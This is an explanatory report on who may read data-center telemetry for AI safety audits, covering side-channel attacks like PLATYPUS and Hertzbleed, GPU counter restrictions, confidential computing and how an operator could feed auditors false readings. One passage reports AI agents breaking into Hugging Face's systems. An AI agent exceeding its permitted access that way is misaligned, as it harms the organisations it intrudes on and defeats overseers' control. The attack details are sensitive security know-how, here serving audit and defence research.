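# Access controls on telemetry for AI safety audits, and their security trade-offs

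## What telemetry is, who can read it and why auditors want it

Telemetry is the measurements and logs that computing systems record about their own operation. In an AI data center, it ranges from the watts a single chip draws to the full record of what an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own by running commands and using software tools) did over several days. Engineers collect most of it to find faults, speed up programs, bill customers and estimate how much electricity a building will use.

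Auditors want telemetry because other evidence about AI companies is thin. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organization by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. The paper covers companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Outside assessors of these companies mostly work from public information, while many details that matter for safety are confidential, sometimes for good reason. Telemetry makes up a good part of that confidential material. If a company's written policy says it monitors its agents for misbehavior, auditors need logs to confirm that the monitoring software ran.

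Nearly all of these chips are GPUs, graphics processors that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. They do two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training makes a model by running vast numbers of examples through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing the weights slightly after each batch to reduce errors. Training the largest models takes weeks or months, with tens of thousands of GPUs or more working together. Inference uses the finished model to turn a prompt into an answer, and the weights stay fixed. Every chatbot reply and every step an agent takes is inference.

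Training and inference leave different physical traces. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a training step as a forward pass, which computes the model's output, a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so it also uses more energy, and changing the software can't avoid this.

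Regulators care about the difference between training and inference because several proposed rules apply only to training. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. At least one proposed international agreement would restrict large training runs but not inference.

### Four layers

The lowest layer consists of physical signals. A working chip draws current, warms up, makes faint sounds and gives off electromagnetic waves, whether or not any software records this. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU, and sampled the current ten million times a second. Anyone who can get close enough with the right instrument can take such a measurement without a password.

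Software collects hardware readings from sensors and counters inside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second through NVML, NVIDIA's interface for this purpose: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction on the link to the rest of the computer. None of the nine contains any code, weights or training data. Performance counters give more detail by counting low-level events such as memory accesses and arithmetic operations, and programmers read them to find out why a program is slow. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the user can reset these counters at will, which is useful for tuning but makes them less reliable as evidence.

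One level above the chip, the software that runs the data center writes operational records, including job schedules, network logs, and lists of who logged in and when. An entry in a job schedule might show that the pretraining team ran a job on 2,048 GPUs from March 3 to March 29. Brundage and colleagues use the term compute accounting for adding up such entries and comparing the total with the computing power a company has declared.

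Content logs hold what people and models wrote, including prompts, answers and agent transcripts. A transcript contains an agent's inputs, its actions and their results, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Transcripts can be enormous. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the agents' behavior using about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

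Telemetry gets easier to read from the bottom layer to the top, but its sensitivity does not rise in quite the same way. A user's private conversation obviously needs protection, and a trace of electrical current might need it too, because it can leak information through a side channel.

### Side channels

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information the program was not meant to output. Similarly, someone who can see a house's electricity meter can work out whether the family is away. If the meter updates every second, they may also be able to tell when the kettle or washing machine is running, but if it updates once a month, they learn very little.

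The power a chip uses varies slightly with the operations it performs and the data it handles, so someone who records it finely enough, over enough repetitions, can sometimes reconstruct a cryptographic key. Electromagnetic fields and sound can reveal keys too. In *Kraken* (2026), Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues inferred the parameters of AI models from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, and found that such attacks can work from a distance and through glass.

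Gargiulo and Kulp remark that research on side channels has mostly consisted of attacks. Attackers have recovered the designs and weights of neural networks, and have reconstructed users' text from the way a model routes its work internally. Defenders have occasionally used side channels too, for example to catch intruders who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's GPUs. An auditor's electrical current probe is also defensive, although the device itself hardly differs from an attacker's.

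### Operators, tenants and auditors

Access to telemetry depends on role. The operator runs the hardware and its system software. A tenant rents time on the operator's machines to run its own programs. The auditor is an outside person or organization that checks claims about an AI system or its operator, by invitation, for a fee or under a law. An AI developer can be an operator in its own data center and a tenant in someone else's at the same time.

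| Layer | Tenant | Operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signals | Nothing, without entry to the building | Everything, with the right instruments | Only what its own instrument or the operator supplies |
| Hardware readings | Usually the basic figures for the GPUs it rents | Everything the chip reports | What the operator passes on |
| Operational records | Its own jobs, accounts and bills | Everything on its machines | Extracts, or inspection on site |
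| Content logs | Its own prompts, outputs and transcripts | Everything, if it also runs the model | Selected logs, under an agreement or a law |

Rahman and Tajdari describe what each party controls. A tenant controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system or the hardware, so the operator can act as a witness when the auditor's question concerns a tenant. Some proposals rely on this and would make cloud companies the record keepers of AI regulation. An operator controls all the software and can rearrange the work as it likes, so when the operator is the party under audit, every hardware reading reaches the auditor through software that the audited company runs. Gargiulo and Kulp describe how the operator could report values that nobody measured, or replay the readings of an authorized job while a hidden one runs. A probe that the auditor owns avoids this, but it requires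 physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site.

### Matching questions to layers

An auditor who wants to know whether anyone trained a large model at a data centre needs several kinds of telemetry. Physical signals and hardware readings can help to show what kind of work a GPU is doing, a task that O'Gara and colleagues call workload classification, but they show little about its scale. A GPU that is clearly training a model may belong to a student's project or to a run of national importance, so the auditor also needs job schedules or network records to see how many other GPUs took part. Even these records can miss the full size of a run, since a developer can split it among several cloud companies so that each sees what looks like a modest customer.

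Auditors can use operational records to check whether safety monitoring ran. The monitoring system's own logs should show when it was active and which agent runs it covered. Checking whether it missed anything is harder, because the auditor has to compare a sample of content logs with the alerts. Power readings would be almost useless here, because an AI model that monitors other models is itself running inference, so its power use would look much like theirs.

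An auditor needs content logs, and preferably more, to find out what an agent did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants incident investigators to have complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and permission to run automatic classifiers over the training data to see how often similar things happened before.

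The hardest question is whether the company's account is complete. An auditor may verify every system the company lists and still not know whether something is missing, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. No single layer settles this, but the auditor can compare layers and look for mismatches, such as GPU hours that no listed job explains. Their scheme has four assurance levels. At the lower two, the auditor misses undisclosed training runs. At the third, good compute accounting should expose the major ones. The highest level adds attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about its own configuration that an outsider can check. In January 2026 they judged that neither of the upper two levels was feasible yet.

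Network records offer another way to check that telemetry is complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every data-carrying wire between a data center and the outside world. The tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only one piece of data. Later the auditor picks some fingerprints and demands the data behind them, which goes to a secure facility for checking. The company keeps the rest private but would find it hard to smuggle out the results of an undeclared job. The tap is still a design, and the paper puts the cost of a demonstration device at roughly a small engineering team's pay for a few months.

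### Controls, and two ways to fail

Companies and chip makers limit access to telemetry by a handful of means, often in combination:

- The operating system can reserve a reading for privileged users, meaning accounts with administrator rights. Linux closes the processor energy meter to ordinary users in this way, and NVIDIA restricts GPU performance counters.
- The system can lower the resolution, giving figures less often, or as averages, or for a group of machines together. This is the monthly electricity meter again.
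- The auditor can read the data on site, on the company's own devices, and leave without copies. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "clean rooms" in which the prospective buyer of a company studies its secrets.
- The audited company can redact a report, taking out sensitive material before publication. The full version may still go to its board and, in some cases, to a regulator.
- The hardware itself can stop reporting, whoever asks. Confidential computing, which keeps the data in a running program hidden even from the machine's operator, turns GPU performance counters off.

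Some papers propose finer controls. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) recommends attaching a policy to each telemetry stream that sets who may read which measurement, for how long, at what geographic detail and for what automated purpose. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that the data center's owner could physically restrict monitoring devices installed by an outsider, so that they transmit only data whose quantity and content both sides have agreed on. O'Gara and colleagues propose that hardware disclose only narrowly specified data, to as few people as possible, and ideally with the owner's knowledge and consent.

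If access controls are too loose, telemetry can leak to an attacker, such as another tenant, a competitor or a spy. The attacker may get in through the auditor. METR (2026) disclosed security incidents, one of which began in March 2026, when a code flaw made a researcher's web application silently stop checking who was logging in. An intruder stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models. As far as METR knows, nobody read its sensitive data in these incidents, though intruders could in principle have reached some sensitive model output. Government access raises a similar worry on a larger scale. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a back door for official eavesdropping. Fears about privacy and about weaknesses in the chip kept it from wide use.

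If access controls are too tight, the auditor sees either nothing or only what the audited company chooses to show. Privilege levels can cause this unintentionally. They protect machines from ordinary users and hostile tenants by sorting people according to administrator rights, which the operator under audit already has and its auditor normally lacks. A rule that stops one cloud customer from spying on another through a power meter therefore doesn't restrict the operator, but the auditor still has to trust the operator to report the reading accurately.

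## Linux closes the processor energy meter to ordinary users

Intel processors have contained an energy meter called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) since 2011, and for years any user of a Linux machine could read it. In November 2020, *PLATYPUS* (Lipp, Kogler and colleagues) showed that these readings were enough to recover encryption keys from other programs on the same computer. Linux developers restricted the meter to administrators on the day the findings became public. The change made shared machines safer, but it also took a useful tool away from people who measure how much electricity computers use.

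### What RAPL reports

Intel built RAPL to keep a processor within its power and heat limits. This requires tracking energy use, so the chip has counters that add up energy in millionths of a joule. One counter covers the whole processor package, another covers its cores, and on many machines a third covers the attached memory. AMD added a similar interface in 2017. *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption* (Raffin and Trystram, 2024) reports tests on several laptops plugged into a wattmeter, in which one further counter matched the consumption of the entire computer.

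Intel's documentation gives one update per millisecond, but Lipp and colleagues found that the counter for the cores changes every 50 microseconds, or 20,000 times a second. A 4 GHz processor still goes through 200,000 clock cycles between updates. An earlier researcher who tried to recover keys through RAPL had concluded that it was too slow.

Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can read the registers that hold the counters directly, but from version 3.13 Linux included a driver called powercap, which copied the values into text files that any logged-in user could open. Intel's guidance on the flaw, *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*, states that there are no explicit use cases for unprivileged software to read the meter, though programmers who measured the energy use of their own code would probably have disagreed.

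### Why energy use depends on the data

A chip represents each bit of data as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes a little energy, and most of a processor's power goes on such changes:

switching power = α × C × V² × F

Here C is the electrical capacitance of the circuit, V is the supply voltage, F is the clock frequency and α is the probability that a bit flips. The data affect α, so multiplying by a number with many ones in its binary form, for example, uses slightly more energy than multiplying by a number with few. Lipp and colleagues spent 627 hours measuring the energy one server processor used to load each of the 256 possible values of a byte, and found that it rose with the number of ones.

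These differences are tiny compared with the noise from everything else the machine is doing, so an attacker has to average. Suppose that two data values differ by 1 unit of energy and that each reading has random noise of 20 units. The average of n readings has a noise of 20/√n, known as its standard error, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √2 × 20/√n. For the 1-unit gap to be four standard errors wide, the attacker needs

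n = 2 × (4 × 20)² = 12,800

readings of each value. At a thousand readings a second, that takes about 13 seconds per value. The number grows with the square of the noise, so ten times as much noise would mean a hundred times as many readings, or about 21 minutes per value.

The researchers guessed a small piece of a key, predicted how energy use would vary if the guess were right, and looked for a correlation between the prediction and the readings. They used a similar rule to judge the results, counting a correlation as meaningful only if it exceeded 4/√N, where N is the number of measurements. With two million measurements, the threshold was about 0.003. The correlation that exposed one key was 0.018, which is very weak but about six times the threshold.

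### What the researchers recovered

Some of the targets were inside enclaves, and the others were in the Linux kernel. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates so that not even the operating system can read it. Enclaves are a form of confidential computing, and Intel's version is called SGX. AES and RSA, in the table, are widely used encryption methods.

| Target | Attacker | Recovered | Time |
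|---|---|---|---|
| AES key in an enclave, little noise | Ordinary user | All 16 bytes | 26 hours |
| AES key in an enclave, realistic conditions | Ordinary user | 12 of 16 bytes, and the rest by trying every combination | 277 hours |
| AES key in a kernel module | Ordinary user | 15 of 16 bytes | 50 hours |
| Location of the kernel in memory | Ordinary user | Exact location | 20 seconds |
| 512-bit RSA key in an enclave | Administrator | Whole key | 100 minutes |

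A single AES encryption uses too little energy to register on the meter, so each measurement in the attack covered about 16 million encryptions, and the attacker had to know the data going in or coming out. Disk encryption or busy network connections could meet these conditions, but many programs never would. Lipp and colleagues acknowledge that whether the attack is practical depends on the target. Still, an earlier team had needed 17 days and an electromagnetic probe next to the chip to extract the same kind of key.

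Linux loads its kernel at one of 512 positions, chosen at random, to make other attacks harder. The researchers used the meter to find the position. Finding it does not reveal a secret by itself, but it makes those other attacks easier. They succeeded in all 500 attempts on a quiet machine. With the processor loaded to 50%, the success rate fell to 22%, but taking ten times as many measurements raised it to 46%.

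The attack is much easier for an administrator, who can largely avoid the problem of slow meter updates by using the operating system to interrupt an enclave and hold it at a single instruction. The researchers read the RSA key mostly from the processor's core voltage, which a separate register reports. For a simplified program with a 2,048-bit key, they estimated that the attack would take 16.5 minutes using the voltage and 23.3 hours using the energy counters. The key they took from a real encryption library had only 512 bits, which is too short for serious use today.

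### Two fixes for two kinds of attacker

The researchers told Intel about the attacks in November 2019 and AMD in June 2020. Intel's flaws received two entries in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws, because the two kinds of attacker need different fixes.

CVE-2020-8694 covers ordinary users' access to the energy readings. In *powercap*, Brown (2020) changed two lines of the Linux driver so that only root, the administrator account, can read the energy files. He didn't switch off the reporting altogether because programs such as thermald, which manages a computer's temperature, need the readings and already run as root.

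This restriction stops someone with an ordinary account from using the meter to spy on other users or on the kernel. It does not stop an administrator, but on most machines that hardly matters, since an administrator can read the memory of ordinary programs anyway. It does matter for enclaves, which are meant to keep secrets from whoever runs the machine.

CVE-2020-8695 covers the attack on enclaves. Intel fixed it in microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. When SGX is on, the processor now distorts the energy figures it gives to software, even software running as root. In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with another. After the fix, the meter may show anything from 165 to 185 joules in either case.

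Intel has redesigned this filter twice. The first version, in 2020, replaced the measured energy with an estimate based on the chip's activity. Of the nine processors in the PLATYPUS tests, only an old model that also estimated its energy use did not leak data values. The estimates could differ from the unfiltered figures by up to 50%, even over a full second. In 2021 Intel switched to adding random noise and varying the timing of updates. The error is now typically under 2% for readings a second apart, but 5–15% for readings a tenth of a second apart. A third version, in 2024, extended the filter to another energy register on server processors, because that register had its own flaw, CVE-2024-23984. This version also scales the noise with the processor's power use, so readings may vary most under full load.

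By the arithmetic above, random noise slows an attack but does not rule it out. Intel claims only that the filter makes secrets much harder to infer. Its list of filtered registers contains only energy counters and does not include the core voltage.

Some fixes arrived late or had to be withdrawn. Ubuntu's *Platypus* (2020) records that the company behind this version of Linux released the kernel fix on November 10 and the microcode on November 11, then withdrew the microcode for one family of processors on November 12 after some machines failed to boot. Red Hat's *CVE-2020-8695 hw* (2020) shows microcode updates for versions of its system going out as late as August 2021. The configuration of some shared machines also left the meter open. *DeepTheft* (2023), an attack that steals the architecture of neural networks through RAPL, found that programs could still read the meter from inside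 Docker, which packages software into isolated containers. Some of Amazon's rented servers also gave access to the registers.

In 2020, the powercap driver did not support AMD's energy meter, but another Linux driver, amd_energy, did. After the disclosure of CVE-2020-12912, Linux closed that driver's readings to ordinary users too. Roeck (2021), in *hwmon*, a change to Linux's hardware-monitoring code, called this restriction "annoying" and proposed letting everyone read the meter again but updating the figure only at random intervals of one to two seconds. In the example above, that would increase the time per value from 13 seconds to more than five hours. An attacker who could make the victim repeat the same operation throughout each interval would need less time, because the counter accumulates energy and the gap between the two values would grow too.

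AMD rejected the compromise. In April 2021 Roeck removed the driver, arguing that ordinary users' access was "the whole point" of hardware monitoring. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior Linux developer, approved the removal, writing "Sad, maybe AMD will fix their hardware someday".

It isn't clear how much information AMD's meter leaked. *Energy Concerns with HPC Systems and Applications* (2023) describes tests in which the readings did not reflect the values being processed, and counts this as a security advantage. Lipp and colleagues, however, found that the readings did reflect those values for one instruction on an AMD desktop processor. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes an attack called Prefetch+Power that worked through AMD's meter.

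### The cost to people who measure energy

Energy researchers like RAPL because it needs no extra equipment and is more accurate than statistical models of power use. Popular tools such as CodeCarbon, Scaphandre and PowerAPI rely on it to estimate how much electricity a program uses. Since the Linux change, any such tool that reads the energy files must run as root or get special permission.

Raffin and Trystram compare the ways of getting permission to read the energy meter. CodeCarbon uses the powercap files, where an administrator can grant one user or tool the right to read a single directory. Likwid, another measurement tool, reads the processor's registers directly. Access to those is all or nothing unless the administrator installs an extra module, so a tool that needs only the energy figures can also read other sensitive registers. Linux's performance-monitoring system is a third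 route, with its own permission. All three give the same information, and none is significantly faster than the others. A research group that controls its own server can therefore restore access in minutes, but someone using a university cluster or a rented machine has to ask the operator.

*Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025) explains that ordinary containers on shared clusters can no longer read the meter, so the operator has to run a separate container with administrator rights on every machine. This restores the measurements but gives an intruder one more privileged program to exploit on each machine.

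The error from Intel's current filter shrinks as the measurement interval grows, so a lab measuring a job's energy use over an hour can largely ignore it. The filter is a bigger problem for a programmer measuring one short function. *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026) studies tools that read RAPL a thousand times a second and presents a kernel module designed to do so with less overhead. With the filter on, readings that fast would be very noisy, however efficient the tool.

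For AI, RAPL's bigger limitation is that it mainly covers the processor and its memory, while GPUs do most of the computation in an AI server. Even for memory, its readings can be incomplete. *Energy Efficiency Aspects of the AMD Zen 2 Architecture* (2021) found that AMD's version did not fully capture the energy of memory accesses. Anyone estimating an AI model's electricity use also needs the GPUs' own power readings, or a meter on the server's power supply.

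An auditor with read access to one directory could still use RAPL to measure a server's processor energy every second to within a few percent, and compare the total with the operator's report of how busy the machine was. The auditor could not tell from this data whether the GPUs were training a model, and would have to trust the operator to pass on the readings unaltered.

### Leaks that need no meter

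*Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that closing the meter is not enough to stop attacks of this kind, because the power use of Intel and AMD processors also leaks through their speed. Until then, closing it had seemed sufficient, since an attacker without power readings seemed to need physical access to the machine, which is much harder to get in a data center.

Modern processors run above their standard clock frequency when they can. Under a heavy load they eventually reach a limit on power or temperature and slow down. How far they slow depends on how much power they are using, which depends on the data they are processing. The data therefore affects the frequency and how long a program takes. Wang and colleagues ran the same instructions on numbers with 16, 32 or 48 ones in binary. The processor moved between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz in all three cases, but spent more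 time at the lower speed when there were more ones.

Anyone who can time a program's replies can observe this, even over a network. The researchers attacked SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, by sending specially built messages that made the server do unusually light work if a guess about one bit of the key was right. They recovered full keys from Cloudflare's version of SIKE in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89. Both versions used constant-time programming, the standard defense against timing attacks. It uses only instructions that take the same number of clock cycles whatever the data, so it fails if the length of a cycle changes.

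Neither fix for PLATYPUS helps here, because the attacker never opens the energy files and Intel's microcode filter changes only the figures reported to software. Intel notes that the processor's internal power control still uses the unfiltered values, so its speed still follows its true power use. A hostile administrator can also lower the power limit to trigger the slowdown. Wang and colleagues cite separate work in which Liu and others extracted AES keys this way.

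*Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers' website, reports that Intel and AMD planned no microcode fix. Turning off the processor's speed boost usually closes the leak, but the researchers advise against it because it slows the system too much. Cloudflare and Microsoft instead added a check that rejects the specially built messages, which made SIKE's decryption step 5% slower in one case and 11% slower in the other. Mathematicians have since broken SIKE for unrelated reasons, but follow-up work in 2023 extended Hertzbleed to ECDSA, a common digital signature method, and showed that a malicious web page could read pixels from another site's page embedded in it.

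*Uncovering Software-Based Power Side-Channel Attacks on Apple M1/M2 Systems* (2023) found the same weakness in power readings open to ordinary users on Apple's computers, and no sign at the time that Apple had fixed it.

More recent attacks exploit the moments when a processor switches tasks. *SleepWalk* (2025) uses the power left over when the processor switches between programs, which an attacker with physical access can measure. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) uses the spike in power when a program goes to sleep to recover the one-time secret numbers behind ECDSA signatures. Anyone who learns one of them can calculate the signer's private key.

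## NVIDIA restricts GPU performance counters, and confidential computing turns them off

In February 2019, NVIDIA changed its drivers so that only administrators could read GPU performance counters by default. This protects users from one another, since researchers had used the counters to spy on other programs on the same GPU. In 2023, NVIDIA began to offer confidential computing on the H100, a data-center GPU, which protects users from the operator. In that mode the hardware turns the counters off for everyone, so an auditor who gets evidence through the operator loses them too.

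### Spying on a shared GPU

*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated a spy program that needed only ordinary user rights. It read the GPU's performance counters through NVIDIA's profiling tools to learn what other programs were doing.

A program can read only the counters for its own work. But programs that share a GPU also share its caches and memory, so each one affects the other's counts. On one card in the study, each block of cores has a small cache that holds 96 pieces of data. Suppose the spy fills this cache with its own data, waits, and then reads all 96 pieces again. If no other program is running, all 96 are still there. If the victim loads 30 pieces of its own during the wait, they replace about 30 of the spy's, and the spy's counter shows about 30 misses.

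In practice, a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so the spy can't tell which step of the victim's work caused a particular miss. The researchers instead recorded the counters repeatedly while the victim ran, and trained a classifier on summary statistics such as the average and spread of each series.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested the attack on a small neural network from a standard set of benchmark programs. They varied the input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and ran the network ten times at each size. The classifier identified the size with an average precision (the share of its guesses that were right) of 88.6%. It recovered only the size of the input layer, chosen from sizes it had seen in training, and not the network's weights, though they describe the result as inferring the network's internal structure.

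The method worked better on web browsers, which use the GPU to draw pages. A classifier used the counters to identify which of 200 popular websites a user was visiting. Its precision was 93%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

The researchers also exploited a separate query that returns the amount of free GPU memory. Each website uses memory in its own pattern, which let them identify the same 200 sites with 90% precision. The spy could also use the query to measure the time between keystrokes in Facebook's password box, usually to within four milliseconds, because the browser redraws the box whenever the user types a character. Earlier research had shown that these intervals give clues about which characters a person typed.

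The spy program has to share a GPU with its victim. This is easy on a desktop computer, where any program can use the graphics card. In a data center, the operator would have to let different customers' programs run on one GPU at the same time, and the researchers assumed the spy was already sharing the victim's GPU. They confirmed the leaks on three NVIDIA GPUs, including a data-center model, but published accuracy figures only for a desktop card.

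### NVIDIA closes the counters by default

The flaw is listed as CVE-2018-6260. An attacker needs local access to the machine and can't exploit the flaw over a network, according to NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (2018), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. NVIDIA rated its severity 2.2 out of 10, or low, in a notice reproduced by Vulners (2018), a vulnerability database. The US database rated it 5.5, or medium, according to the record in GCVE, another public catalog.

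Both scores come from the same formula, which adds one number for how easy the attack is and another for how much harm it does, then rounds the total up to the next tenth.

| | NVIDIA | US database |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the attack | High | Low |
| Another user has to do something | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Points for ease | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Points for harm | 1.4 | 3.6 |
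| Score | 2.2 | 5.5 |

About two thirds of the gap comes from the harm rating. NVIDIA's rating seems closer to the evidence, since the researchers used the counters to recover the size of one layer and the names of some websites, while the keystroke timings came from the memory query, not the counters. It is less clear why NVIDIA considered the attack complex. The attacker has to train a classifier beforehand, but any ordinary program on a desktop computer could then do the spying.

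Naghibijouybari and colleagues suggested making readings less precise or limiting how often a program could request them, rather than removing the counters, which programmers need. They tested both ideas on the memory query with 50 websites. With the spy limited to two queries a second, the classifier still reached about 40% precision. Rounding the memory figure to steps of 8 megabytes cut precision to about 7%. Combining steps of 4 megabytes with a limit on queries cut it to almost 4%, close to the 2% expected from random guessing. They expected similar limits to work for the counters but did not test this.

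NVIDIA restricted who could read the counters but did not change their precision. The researchers' university, UC Riverside (2018), reported that NVIDIA at first planned only to give administrators the option of restricting access. The drivers released in February 2019 restricted it by default. NVIDIA still gives "security reasons" for the restriction on the settings page where an administrator can open the counters to all users. The company's description of the flaw does not mention the memory query, which identified websites nearly as well as the counters did.

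Ordinary users who try to profile a program now get an error message, and NVIDIA's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, named after the error, explains how to grant access. For years, an administrator had to either open the counters to every user on a machine or give selected users much broader rights. Starting with driver version R610, an administrator can give a specific user or group access to the counters without any other special rights, and can choose whether they see activity from only their own programs or from the whole GPU.

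The new permission would suit an auditor, whose account could read the counters but not change the machine's settings. However, the permission applies to every GPU the account can use, and the operator can't limit it to one. The auditor would also depend on the operator to create the account and to leave the driver's figures unaltered, as with the processor's energy meter.

### Processor counters still leak

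Ordinary users can often still read counters on a computer's main processor. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad (2026) used them to learn about images that a person was analyzing with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both pictures and text. The person runs the model on their own computer, perhaps to keep medical scans from reaching a cloud company. The attacking program runs under the same user account but can't read the model's memory or capture the screen.

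Much of the leak comes from how recent models prepare images. They cut each image into tiles according to its shape and add a reduced view of the whole, so the number of pieces is

N = m × n + 1

for a grid of m by n tiles. A tall image gives a grid of 1 × 2 and three pieces, while a square one gives a grid of 2 × 2 and five pieces. On an Intel desktop processor, a model called LLaVA-NeXT took about 49 seconds for a tall image and 111 seconds for a square one. The times never overlapped, so a spy that merely watched how long the processor stayed busy could always tell the two shapes apart. This requires no counters at all.

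The counters help to show what is in the image. Square images of the same size took almost the same time whatever they contained, but the number of misses in the processor's largest cache varied slightly. It averaged 16.9 billion for random noise, 17.6 billion for a page of text and 17.9 billion for an X-ray. Hadad trained a simple classifier on time and cache misses for four kinds of image: medical reports and chest X-rays, both tall, and encrypted data and technical drawings, both square. It was right 84% of the time and found 93% of the X-rays. With time alone, it could have identified the shape but would have had to guess between the two kinds of image with that shape, so it would have been right about half the time.

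All the images were synthetic, and real scans may be harder to tell apart. On an AMD processor with a 64-megabyte cache instead of a 30-megabyte one, noise and X-rays caused the same number of cache misses, so the spy could learn only the shape.

Linux has a setting that controls who may read processor counters. Some systems already block ordinary users, but Hadad notes that AI developers often loosen the setting to tune their programs. He recommends a stricter default, much like NVIDIA's for GPUs. This would leave the timing leak open, and closing it would add far more overhead. Padding every image to five pieces would hide its shape but make a tall image take 126% longer to process.

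### Hiding a program from the operator

Administrator-only access doesn't protect a tenant who distrusts the operator. A hospital might want to run a model on patient records in a rented data center without exposing them to the operator, or an AI company might want to run its model there without letting the operator copy the weights.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA white paper, describes how the H100 handles this. The tenant's program runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the physical one. Recent AMD and Intel processors can protect a virtual machine's memory so that the operator can't read it, but then the GPU can't read it either. The virtual machine therefore encrypts its data and puts it in an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there, decrypts it inside the chip, does the computation,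 and encrypts the results before sending them back. The operator can read the bounce buffer but sees only encrypted data, as does anyone who taps the wires between the processor and the GPU.

Each message also uses a counter value that both ends track separately. If someone records a message and sends it again later, the values no longer match and decryption fails.

NVIDIA leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope for confidential computing, and the operator can still cut the power. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, which sits in the same package as the chip, because NVIDIA considers it safe from everyday physical attack tools. Excluding sophisticated physical attacks is reasonable for a hospital that rents from a large cloud company, but much less so for an auditor whose subject owns the building and has time to open the machines.

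Confidential mode slows some programs more than others. NVIDIA reports in a technical blog post on the H100 that computation inside the GPU runs at its normal speed, but encryption limits traffic between the CPU and GPU to about 4 gigabytes a second. The slowdown is therefore small for programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data, as large AI models do.

Scale has been a bigger obstacle to using confidential computing in large training runs. NVIDIA's (2025) August release notes listed support for only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, or eight H100-generation GPUs in a mode that does not encrypt the traffic between them. Neither mode supported direct transfers between GPUs and the network, which large clusters normally use. NVIDIA now offers the protection across a whole rack of its Rubin GPUs, according to its product page *Confidential AI Solutions*.

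### How a GPU proves its identity

Encryption is of little use if the tenant can't tell whether the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. Attestation provides the evidence. Nertney sets out the process, which in outline goes like this:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU and destroys all other copies. It keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate for the chip.
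2. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it records measurements of its software and settings.
3. The tenant's software generates a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU.
4. The GPU adds this number to its measurements and signs the result with an attestation key. The GPU derives this key at each full reset, and the factory key signs the certificate for it.
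5. The tenant sends the signed report to NVIDIA's attestation service. A tenant without an internet connection can check the report locally, at the risk of using outdated information.
6. The service checks that the signature is valid, that the certificates trace back to NVIDIA, and that NVIDIA has not revoked them. It also rejects a random number it has seen for the same GPU in the past 24 hours, which stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
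7. The service fetches the expected measurements for that GPU model and driver version, to compare with those in the report.
8. If all is well, the tenant's software marks the GPU as ready. Until then, the driver accepts no work.

The GPU's attestation establishes that it is a real NVIDIA product with known firmware in a known mode, but does not identify the tenant's program. That requires a separate attestation of the virtual machine, which depends on the processor and often on the cloud company's service. An auditor who wants to know what ran on a machine needs both reports, and must have examined the program beforehand to recognize it.

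### Which readings survive

Nertney explains that counters could reveal how a tenant is using the GPU, creating a side channel. In confidential mode, limiting them to administrators would be pointless, so the GPU disables them for everyone. Similarly, Intel distorted its processors' energy readings, even for administrators, to protect enclaves.

Operators can also monitor a GPU through the management controller, a small separate computer in most servers that lets technicians update firmware and check hardware remotely. It can normally read the GPU's temperature and performance counters. In confidential mode, the H100 blocks any path that might expose tenant data and leaves only an anonymous "card health" reading. Nertney does not explain what this reading includes, so it is unclear whether an operator can still use the controller to read the GPU's power draw.

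An operations guide from late 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) adds restrictions to those in the white paper, and the table lists both sets together.

| Reading or tool | In confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Performance counters | Off for everyone |
| Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's profiling tool | Blocked by the GPU's firewalls |
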